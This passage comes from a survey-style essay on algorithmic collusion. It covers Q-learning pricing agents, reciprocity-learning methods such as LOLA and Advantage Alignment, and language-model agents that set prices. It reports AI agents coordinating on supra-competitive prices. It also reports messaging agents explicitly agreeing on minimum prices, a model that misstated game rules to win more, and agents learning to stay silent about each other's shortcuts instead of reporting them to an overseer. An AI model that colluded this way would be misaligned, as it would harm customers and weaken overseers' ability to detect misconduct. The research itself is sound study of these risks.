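A profitable plan may require good choices in several of these neglected states. If an agent cuts its price once at random, its poor choices over the next few periods make the cut unprofitable, and the update lowers its estimate of the value of cutting. Eventually it stops trying cuts. Its estimates may then be accurate for everything it still encounters but wrong about the plans it never tries. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a related result where incomplete learning keeps Q-learning firms at high prices.

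Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reasoned that a finer price grid should weaken coordination by spreading the same exploration over more states. As they predicted, the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. But Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of 70 per cent with 100 prices when they trained agents until the agents' behaviour settled. The price index and profit gain measure different things, and the fixed training time in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's experiment may explain part of the decline.

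### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues (2023) call collusion genuine when a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains high prices, and spurious when agents charge high prices only because they have missed a chance to earn more. To tell the two apart, they trained agents under conditions that make punishment impossible or irrelevant.

The products in this experiment were identical. Each unit cost 1 to make, and customers would pay up to 2. Some agents explored at random, as in 2020. Others used optimistic initialisation, in which every table entry starts above any value the agent could achieve. Trying a price lowers its entry, which leads the agent to try other prices whose entries are still high, so it explores without choosing at random.

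| Agents | Random exploration | Optimistic initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Price of about 1.07, the lowest on the grid above cost | Price well above cost |
| One period of memory, discount factor near 0 | Competitive prices | High prices |
| One period of memory, high discount factor | Over 80% of monopoly profit | High prices |

With random exploration, high prices appeared only when agents could remember a price cut and gave weight to future profit. In those cases, a forced cut also triggered punishment. It did not when optimistic initialisation had produced high prices without memory or weight on future profit. The high prices in the 2020 design are therefore hard to explain as mistakes alone, because they depended on the two conditions that punishment needs.

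This is the best evidence for the punishment reading, and the 2026 re-test does not address it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied only agents with one period of memory and a discount factor of 0.95. Their results and the 2023 results could both be right if retaliation during training taught the agents to stop cutting prices but left them with policies that a more capable competitor could exploit.

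The two teams disagree about which deviations must be unprofitable. Both find that a one-period price cut usually loses money. Calvano and colleagues consider the collusion genuine because the rival responds to such a cut by punishing it, and because this response depends on the agents' patience. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso require that no plan for deviating be profitable, and they describe the deterrence they found as incomplete. The weaker standard is enough to explain why two Q-learning agents, which test one random price at a time, keep their prices high. The stronger standard matters if a firm can study its rival's program and compute a reply, or replace its own agent with a better one. On the present evidence, the agents deter isolated price cuts but not a well-planned deviation.

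Other experiments show that learning agents can acquire recognisable punishments, though not reliably. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a Q-learning agent that learned to punish a deviation for one period. In the two-price simulations of *Artificial Collusion*, 41 per cent of 1,000 runs ended with both agents playing win-stay lose-shift and 2.4 per cent with both playing grim trigger. Another 3.6 per cent ended with both always charging the low price, and about 53 per cent did not end in an equilibrium. Both agents still charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time, so much of the high pricing must have come from pairs without an enforcing equilibrium.

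Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained agents with soft actor-critic, which can choose any price instead of one from a grid. The agents could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, far sooner than Q-learning agents. In 36 per cent of simulations, learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable. In the others, the gain available from deviating was typically a few hundredths of a per cent, so the agents had little to learn from. The abstract gives this result for one-period deviations, so it does not show whether longer deviations would have been profitable.

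### High prices that need no punishment

Even agents with no memory can fall into a pattern that resembles defection, punishment and forgiveness. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies two Q-learning agents that each have two dollars and can keep them or invest them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally. With g at 1.8, each agent ends with $3.60 if both invest and $2 if both keep their money. If only one invests, it ends with $1.80 and the other with $3.80. Each agent therefore earns more by keeping its money, whatever the other does.

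While both agents invest, each occasionally tries keeping its money and receives 3.8. Its estimate for keeping rises until it exceeds its estimate for investing, and the agent switches. Its partner now does badly by investing and soon switches too. Both then receive only 2, and because they keep their money in almost every round, their estimates for keeping fall quickly. They rarely try investing, so their estimates for investing stay near the values they had when both invested. These soon exceed the estimates for keeping, and both agents return to investing.

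Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but their estimates move together because each one's payoff depends on what both do. In a simplified mathematical version with identical starting estimates, the cycle can occur when the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

This threshold is about 67 per cent for g = 1.8 and 18 per cent for g = 1.2, so the cycle needs less exploration when cooperation is less rewarding. The cycle disappears if the agents update their estimates for both actions at the same speed.

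Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think coupling may explain how their pairs came to coordinate. It cannot fully explain the 2020 results, because agents without memory priced competitively in the 2023 experiment when they explored at random in the same way.

The update rule matters for a similar reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared agents that learn only about the price they charged with agents that also calculate what other prices would have earned. When the agents gave no weight to future profit, those that made the extra calculation priced competitively, while the others could end up close to the monopoly price. Threats cannot explain that difference, because neither kind of agent took later losses into account. Calvano and colleagues trace these high prices to optimistic initialisation. They also note that the extra calculation requires information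 about the market that an agent learning purely by trial and error does not have.

In all these explanations, the agents fail to find a better policy. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices can arise even when both sellers optimise successfully. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns almost as much as the best fixed price would have earned in hindsight. The second seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution, whatever its rival charges.

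Suppose the monopoly price is 1, costs are zero and the cheaper seller takes the whole market. The second seller picks its price at random, so that it exceeds any level p between 0.37 and 1 with probability 0.37/p. The first seller then earns about 0.37 at every price in that range, and a slight change to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the most profitable. The second seller undercuts that price 63 per cent of the time and also earns about 0.37. Customers pay 0.74 on average, although competition would drive the price almost to zero. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that such a pair, with a stricter type of no-regret algorithm, can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by deploying a different algorithm.

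*Algorithmic Collusion without Threats* suggests widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to cover cases where prices stay high although one seller is a learning algorithm and the other draws its prices from a fixed distribution. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects that collusion requires both sellers to take part. In these cases the learning seller does what a competitive seller should, and only the seller with the fixed distribution behaves uncompetitively. But customers pay the high price whether or not it counts as collusion. Hartline accepts that a regulator may struggle to tell a seller that manipulates the market from one that prices naively, and argues that keeping prices competitive would mean regulating both kinds of seller.

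## Agents trained to reciprocate in social dilemmas

Economists worry that pricing programs may cooperate too well, whereas researchers in multi-agent learning have mostly worried that agents will fail to cooperate when all of them would gain by it. These researchers study social dilemmas, games in which each player does better by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if all the players are selfish. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. An agent that always cooperates in such a game can be exploited, so many of these researchers want agents to learn reciprocity. They are deliberately trying to produce the punish-and-forgive behaviour that Calvano and colleagues believed their pricing agents had learned unprompted.

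### Why ordinary learners defect

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.96. An agent's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each agent loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. A lone defector loses nothing, while its partner loses 3. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers an agent's score by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2.

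An ordinary independent learner improves its own policy as if its partner's policy were fixed. Over 50 training runs, pairs of such learners ended with an average reward of −1.98 per round, almost exactly the reward for mutual defection.

A simplified example, invented here, shows why. Suppose B cooperates with probability c in every round. A cooperates with probability q after B defects and q + r after B cooperates, so r measures how strongly A reciprocates. Ignoring discounting, the average payoffs per round are

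A: −2 + 2c − (q + rc)

B: −2 − c + 2(q + rc).

As long as c stays fixed, raising q or r only makes A cooperate more often, which reduces A's reward. A therefore lowers both. B benefits from cooperating more often only if r is above 0.5, so once A stops reciprocating, B learns to defect too.

### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, drops the assumption that the partner's policy stays fixed. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of A's and B's policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total discounted rewards. The gradient with respect to θ₁, written ∇₁, is the direction in which a small change in A's policy raises a quantity fastest, and ∇₂ is the same for θ₂ and B's policy. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ by α∇₁V₁, where α is its step size.

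A LOLA agent assumes that B is about to take one ordinary learning step, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, where η is B's step size. It then maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its own expected reward after B has taken that step. A can influence the step because A's conduct determines what pays for B. For small steps, the rule is approximately

change in θ₁ = α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the ordinary update. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how A's reward would respond to a change in B's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in A's policy would alter B's next update. The ᵀ marks a transpose, a rearrangement needed to multiply the two. The product favours changes to A's policy that lead B to learn behaviour that benefits A.

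In the example, an ordinary learner faces a slope of −c for r, so it reciprocates less. B's cooperation is worth 2 − r to A, and each unit of r adds 2 to B's incentive to cooperate, so LOLA adds 2η(2 − r) to the slope. With r at 0 and c at 0.5, the total slope is 4η − 0.5, which is positive when η is above 0.125. LOLA adds nothing to the slope for q, because A's unconditional cooperation does not change B's incentive to cooperate. A therefore becomes more responsive and cooperates less unconditionally, moving towards tit-for-tat.

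Foerster and colleagues ran the experiments both with exact gradients and with gradients that the agents estimated from play, and got much the same results.

| Pair of agents | Probability of playing tit-for-tat | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA agents, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Ordinary learners, estimated gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 |
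| LOLA agents, estimated gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 |

The rewards are easier to interpret than the tit-for-tat figures. If a fifth of the ordinary pairs had cooperated throughout, their average reward would have been about −1.8.

When a LOLA agent played against an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent lost 1.28 points per round and the learner lost 1.54. Both did better than they would have under mutual defection, but the LOLA agent benefited more.

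LOLA is now mainly of historical interest. It needs the partner's parameters, or an estimate of them. In a grid game where agents should collect only coins of their own colour, about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, but only about 60 per cent were when the agents had to infer the partner's policy from its actions. The computation LOLA requires also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. *COLA* (2022) points out that each LOLA agent assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) refines the method further.

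Later work replaced the gradient calculation with trial and error over longer stretches of learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that learning-aware agents trained this way first learned to extort ordinary learners. An extorting agent reciprocates just enough to make cooperation its partner's best reply, and keeps more than half of the gains. When two such agents met, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and extortion gave way to cooperation. This shift occurred in groups that mixed ordinary and learning-aware agents, but not in groups of learning-aware agents alone.

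### Working out the partner during the game

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without giving any agent a model of its partner's learning. Their agents are small recurrent networks that read the whole history of a game before each move, so they can adjust to a partner during a game even though their parameters change only between games. This is in-context learning, which large language models also do when they adapt to the text they are given.

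Each game lasts 100 rounds. In each round, both agents get 1 point if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and its partner loses 1. In theory, cooperation breaks down when agents know which round is last, but Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for networks of this size to behave as if the game had no end.

Weis and colleagues trained agents that played half their games against other learning agents and half against scripted agents, without being told which kind of partner they had. Each scripted agent had five probabilities of cooperating, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The researchers tried two training methods. One was a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called A2C. In the other, the network learned to predict how games unfold and used its predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead before choosing a move. Under both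 methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over 10 training runs.

To find out why, the researchers reproduced the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against scripted partners. It learned to identify each one's habits within a game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because a partner that always looks for the best reply can be led into cooperating on poor terms. The extorting agent earned about 0.9 per round with the predictive method and about 1.25 with A2C.
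3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each one's pressure led the other to cooperate more within a game, and the updates between games reinforced the change. Some A2C pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

Training in the mixed population combines these stages. The scripted partners keep each learner adaptable, which lets the other learners shape its behavior.

Two controls support this account, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents trained without scripted partners. In the other, they were told at the start of each game whom they were facing and, if the partner was scripted, its exact probabilities. The second control is more informative because its agents met the same variety of partners but did not have to work out whom they faced.

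Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, since they train on varied material and already learn in context. However, their evidence comes from networks with 128 hidden units, and the closest test with language models had the opposite result. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models by ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play. Every model became greedy, even those that were fairly cooperative at first. Adding earlier versions of a model as training partners did not help. This does not refute Weis and colleagues, because past versions of one model are far less varied than strategies drawn at random.

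Piche and colleagues did obtain reciprocity by changing the learning rule. Their method, Advantage Alignment, uses the advantage of a move, meaning how much better it turned out than the average alternative. The credit for one of A's moves is

A's advantage + βδ × B's advantage × (discounted sum of A's earlier advantages),

where δ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. If A has been doing well, the sum is positive and the rule reinforces moves that also help B. If A has been doing badly, the rule reinforces moves that hurt B. With this term, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 2.96 points in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3. Without it, the average was 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection.

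The researchers then froze the trained models and set new ones to maximise their own reward against them in a coin-dividing game. This test resembles the best-reply calculation that exposed the pricing agents. The new models settled on cooperation. Against a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, the same procedure produced an agent that misstated the rules to win more coins. A new model might still have missed a profitable plan, because it searched by trial and error rather than exhaustively. The method is also unreliable, as two of eight training runs ended in greedy play and all three runs on a model from another family broke down.

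### Partners never met before

Pairs of Q-learning agents lost most of their coordination when experimenters matched them with unfamiliar partners. Reciprocity might transfer better to new partners, because it depends less on a particular partner's habits and only requires the partner to respond to how it is treated.

Piche and colleagues' agents passed a simple version of this test. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with a scripted partner that always cooperated and lost only the first round against one that always defected, though they had trained with neither. These are the easiest unfamiliar partners to figure out, but in the coin-dividing game the agents also met models trained separately with ordinary reinforcement learning. They earned slightly less than greedy models (26.2 points per round against 30.0) and more than cooperative ones (44.9 against 37.1). However, whenever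 two Advantage Alignment agents met, both came from the same training run, so the results do not show whether separately trained reciprocators would cooperate with each other.

The most extensive cross-play results come from Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. They trained a small network, DUOS, to act as a learning rule that adjusts an agent's policy after each 20-round match, based on the agent's own experience. Its training partners included copies of itself, ordinary learners, fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, and agents trained to exploit it. The table shows average rewards per round over 50 matches, in a game where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1. M-FOS and SHAPER are earlier methods that learn by trial and error how to influence a partner's learning.

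| Partner | Reward of the DUOS agent | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS, from the same or another training run | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| LOLA with an estimated partner policy | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| SHAPER | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| Ordinary learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |

Agents from separate DUOS training runs learned to cooperate with each other much as identical copies did. The pricing agents did not achieve this much, but the result is not a strict test of cooperation between strangers. The separate runs used the same method and the same mix of partners. Every agent also starts with a random policy and keeps learning throughout, so it carries over a learning rule from training rather than a finished strategy.

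Agents trained by different methods cooperated much less. M-FOS and SHAPER, for example, earned only about 1.4 points each when they met. M-FOS also did badly against copies of itself, so unfamiliarity does not fully explain the low scores.

When DUOS agents played against ordinary learners, the ordinary learner was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds by the end and the DUOS agent in 16.4 per cent, which shows that DUOS agents are not inherently cooperative. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) similarly reports that one method led language models to exploit their partners in some games and reach mutually beneficial outcomes in others.

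An agent that is still learning may not need training in reciprocity to cooperate with a partner that reciprocates. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, trained an agent with one cooperative policy, one hostile policy, and a rule for switching between them based on how its partner behaves. They then froze the agent and paired it with standard learners that would otherwise have learned to defect. The learners came to cooperate because the frozen agent made cooperation rewarding.

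Studies of varied training partners mostly use tasks in which all agents want the same outcome. In a foraging task, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) found that when both the partner and the environment were new, agents trained in varied environments did about half as well as agents that had also trained with a varied population of partners. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) found that the kind of variety also matters. Agents trained with partners from two standard procedures came to depend on the procedure that had produced them, while agents trained with deliberately slow and inconsistent partners did not. Because no agent gains by defecting in such tasks, these results show that agents can learn to adapt to unfamiliar habits, but not that they will reciprocate with an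 unfamiliar partner.

### The dual-use argument

LOLA's formula includes only the two players' rewards, so it leaves out any harm their cooperation does to others. Piche and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the earlier example of two agents that review each other's work. If "cooperate" means staying silent about a partner's shortcuts, a method that raises the average reward from 1.0 to 2.96 does so by teaching the agents to stay silent. Reciprocity would then defeat the purpose of the overseer's rewards for reports.

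In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argue that better cooperation would help with problems ranging from road traffic to pandemic preparedness. They also warn that agents can use cooperative skills to exclude others, and that some of these skills are close to those needed for coercion. They propose studying these dangers as part of the field and directing the skills towards human welfare. They define the field's aim as helping individuals, human and machine, to improve their joint welfare. This definition does not specify whose welfare counts, and the experiments above count only that of the two players. If the group also includes the overseer and the customers, agents that keep quiet about each other's shortcuts are not cooperating in this sense.

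*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines collusion as unwanted cooperation and treats it as a separate type of failure from miscoordination and conflict. On that view, reducing conflict does not show that agents are safe from collusion, and a method that reduces one could worsen the other. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which introduced a negotiation game for testing language models, acknowledges that it is unclear how to build cooperative ability without also enabling collusion against human overseers.

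*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that cooperative agents would be better at jointly restraining an agent that seeks power. They might be, but restraining another agent often begins with reporting it, and an agent that has learned to punish reports would discourage others from making them. The argument holds only if the agents also cooperate with the people they answer to.

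Holding back research on reciprocity might not remove the risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that capable agents will collude whenever it serves their goals, even if no one programs them to. The evidence so far is mixed. Ordinary training made Piche and colleagues' language models less cooperative, which suggests that reciprocity does not come automatically. But Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate when trained by standard methods with a varied set of partners, so a developer could produce reciprocity without intending to.

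The experiments cannot show whether agents would reciprocate only when people permit it, because none of the games has a third party who loses when the players cooperate. A direct test would train agents to reciprocate where cooperation is welcome, then add an overseer whose payoff falls whenever the agents shield each other.

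## Language models prompted to set prices

A firm can have a language model set its prices without training it, by giving it instructions in ordinary English, showing it recent sales and asking for a price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents prompted this way into the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning, and found high prices within 300 periods. A one-page abstract of the study appears in the proceedings of the 2026 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, and the latest full version dates from August 2026, but the main runs took place in December 2023 and January 2024, with the 0613 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.

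### Two prompts, two price levels

The market again has a Nash price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Before choosing a price, each agent reads its cost per unit, a price above which nobody would buy, and the last 100 periods of both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. It is not given the demand formula or told that its rival is a program. GPT-4 retains nothing from one call to the next, so the agent also writes a file of plans and a file of insights, which go into its next prompt. When a GPT-4 agent had a market to itself, it settled on the monopoly price in all 12 runs with these notes, but in only 6 of 12 when Fish and colleagues erased them after every period.

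The researchers compared two prompts that both make long-run profit the top priority and encourage exploration. The profit prompt adds a warning not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The sales prompt permits aggressive experiments and mentions that undercutting the competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither prompt suggests cooperating or retaliating.

Over the last 50 periods, agents with the sales prompt charged 1.69 on average, and their profits were slightly more than halfway from the Nash level to the monopoly level. Agents with the profit prompt charged more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to the monopoly profit. Agents with either prompt answered yes, 20 times out of 20, when asked whether a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, so the sales prompt gave them no new information about demand. In February 2026 the researchers repeated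 the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79, and profits were a little under halfway from the Nash level to the monopoly level.

Wording had a similar effect in auctions. Bidders earned 11.5 per cent of the item's value on average when told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6 per cent when told that higher bids win more often. A merchant could easily choose the more harmful wording in good faith. Asking the model would not help much, since ChatGPT's response to the researchers was that it would not lead a seller into collusion.

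### Signs of punishment

Of some 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mention price wars, and 221 of those are closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. To find out whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound each run to its early periods, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, emptied its insights file and let it set its price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount. Emptying the insights file cannot explain both a rise and a fall, so the content of the plans must have affected the price.

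This shows that a plan to avoid a price war raises an agent's price, but it doesn't show that the rival would start one. For evidence on the rival's behavior, Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price followed the other's in ordinary play. With the profit prompt, when one agent's price was 0.10 lower, the other's was about 0.01 lower in the next period, and the effect then faded by roughly half each period. With the sales prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. They consider these results consistent with agents rewarding and punishing each other's pricing, and doing so more strongly where prices are higher.

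The agents' estimated response to a rival's price changes is also consistent with ordinary competition. The demand formula implies that a seller interested only in the current period would lower its price by about 0.04 when its rival's fell by 0.10, which is more than these agents did. The estimated response would also do little to deter undercutting. In the 2020 experiment, a cut from 1.78 to 1.58 earned an extra 0.03 in that period. A rival responding at the estimated rate would lower its own price by only 0.02 in the next period, compared with 0.24 for the Q-learning rival. If the undercutter went straight back to 1.78, its later losses would total about 0.02, so the cut would be profitable. The agents might react more sharply to a large, sudden cut than to everyday price changes, but these estimates cannot show whether they would.

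### Partners without joint training

The GPT-4 agents had no joint training, whereas the Q-learning agents needed long joint training to coordinate and mostly failed to do so with new partners. The GPT-4 agents started with whatever they had learned about competition from their training text, and adapted by reading the market history. Two firms using such models could therefore coordinate soon after their models first interact.

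Two copies of GPT-4, however, share the same tendencies, much as agents do in self-play. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired a language model with a much less familiar partner, a simple rule that raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it by one step after none. From the third period, the model matched the rule's price exactly. The two then split the customers, which counted as a sale for the rule, so it raised its price again and the model followed. Both reached the highest permitted price in period 21 and stayed there.

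An agent that can coordinate with an unfamiliar partner from the start can also lose a lot of money to that partner. Another partner, a learning algorithm called coin betting, exploited the model by keeping its price one or two steps below the model's, and took 71 per cent of the profit over 300 periods. The model kept its price high for about 200 periods before giving up.

### Differences between two sellers

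Competing firms may well choose different models, or give the same model different instructions. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent using the profit prompt with one using the sales prompt, both charged more than the Nash price, but the agent with the profit prompt charged the higher price of the two and earned less.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied several other features one at a time. They mainly used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and repeated some tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The prompt stated each agent's discount factor, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. A run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

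| Pair of sellers | Average price, DeepSeek-R1 | Average price, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.78 | not tested |
| Language model and Q-learning agent, still learning | 1.58 | not tested |
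| Language model and Q-learning agent, learning off | 1.51 | not tested |

The Q-learning pairs never met the stopping rule, so their figures are the lower of the two prices at the end of each run. In the other pairs, differences in patience or information lowered the price substantially, but differences in model size barely affected it. Pairs of different-sized models took longer to converge, 458 periods on average instead of 195. In the run the researchers describe in detail, the larger model held its price fairly steady until the smaller one settled on a price close to it, and then charged slightly less.

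To explain the effect of information, Keppo and colleagues adapt the threshold for grim trigger. If a rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ, deterring the cut requires

δ ≥ gain / (gain + ρ × loss),

where the gain is the extra profit in the period of the cut and the loss is the fall in profit in each later period. With the figures from the 2020 market, 0.074 and 0.115, the threshold rises from 0.39 when the rival notices every cut to 0.56 when it notices half. The experiment agrees with the direction of this prediction, but it is a loose test of the mechanism. Demand in the simulation has no random element, so an agent that could not see its rival's price could still have inferred a cut from a fall in its own sales.

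How fragile the high prices look also depends on the model. GPT-5-mini's mixed pairs charged less than its patient pairs but still more than the monopoly price, although each figure comes from only five runs. An explicit instruction to avoid collusion had a much larger effect, lowering the prices of patient GPT-5-mini pairs to 1.04, barely above cost and well below the Nash price. Firms have little reason to add such an instruction, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that regulators could check whether firms had done so.

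The same study reports that five sellers fail to sustain collusion, but it compares every price with the Nash price for two sellers. The Nash price falls as sellers join the market. The table gives the Nash and monopoly prices that the demand formula implies for each number of sellers, along with a collusion index based on prices.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Price index |
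|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

A group of three sellers reached the monopoly price. In a group of five, prices never settled, and even the cheapest seller charged on average about 15 per cent more than the Nash price. Comparing that seller's prices with the two-seller benchmark would incorrectly put the difference at 3 per cent.

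### Four models in one market

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed models from four providers in a four-firm market. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each the cheapest its provider offered in September 2026, with reasoning at the lowest setting. Agents received a shortened version of the profit prompt and saw the last 20 periods. The index below measures profits, and each row covers 20 runs of 200 periods.

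| Firms in the market | Profit index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
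| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

A low profit index can result from overpricing as well as from competition. The four GPT firms usually drifted to prices far above the monopoly level of 2.05, which drove customers away and left both the firms and their customers worse off than they would have been under a well-run cartel.

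Gemini raised market prices, mainly by opening high. It started at 3.00 in every run, while Claude always started at 2.50 and the opening prices of GPT and DeepSeek varied. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly settled, except in markets with GPT. Markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. For example, DeepSeek firms earned far more when two of them competed with two Gemini firms than when they competed only with each other.

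Gemini's partners collected more of the profit. In that market, the DeepSeek firms charged 1.79 and the Gemini firms 1.85, and this small gap gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87 against Gemini's 0.59. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee reports the same order in markets with one firm of each kind, although Claude's index there was higher than DeepSeek's (0.16 against 0.12).

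These mixed markets are closer to a stranger test than markets with two copies of one model, although the agents keep adapting to the history they read. Gemini and Claude firms still settled at almost the full monopoly profit in all 20 runs. Overall, mixing models did not reliably raise or lower collusion. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effects of particular combinations are also uncertain, because most are not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

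### What each agent can see

The same model can behave very differently depending on how a firm connects it to the market. Bichler and colleagues studied a market with identical products in which the cheapest seller wins every customer, so competition should push the price close to cost. When two agents read raw price histories and set a new price every period, consumers received 15 per cent of the total benefit from trade. Consumers received 95 per cent when the agents read only summaries of their own results and chose a probability distribution over prices every 25 or 50 periods.

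The researchers changed one feature at a time in a market like Calvano's to see which mattered. Choosing a distribution of prices instead of a single price made no difference. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the price index, and so did replacing the raw history with a summary. Both results come from five runs that varied widely.

Hiding prices did not always protect customers when the two sellers used different set-ups. In one run, one agent had a raw history and the other a summary, and each could see the other's price. Over the last 100 periods, the first agent always charged the maximum. The second matched it two-thirds of the time, otherwise undercut it by one step, and earned 66 per cent of the profit. In another run, the second agent could not see its rival's prices. Prices then rose and fell in cycles but stayed well above cost, and the second agent still earned 71 per cent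 of the profit. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern anchoring and harvesting, because one agent keeps its price high and the other profits by staying just below it.

The roles can vary. In a similar market with a different model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent with the raw history took 96 per cent. These are single runs, so they show that such patterns can occur but not how often.

Firms might adopt language models even if they don't expect higher prices. Agents with summaries earned 71 to 72 per cent of the profit against four standard learning algorithms over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting the algorithms while those were still exploring. If several firms adopted models for this profit advantage, their models would face each other.

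### Agents that can talk

In all of these experiments, agents could communicate only through their prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which some agents could also message each other privately. The game had three to eight agents, each with the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. The agents with private messaging began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which firm would cover which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

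Anthropic then removed the direct channels. The agents could still read a public board of listings, and they matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic regards this as collusion too, but identical prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreement. Anthropic does not report how high the prices were, and sellers with identical products and costs would also charge the same price under perfect competition. It attributes the matching to conformity, the tendency of copies of a model to make similar choices in similar situations. If that is right, the agents could have been responding separately to the same market.

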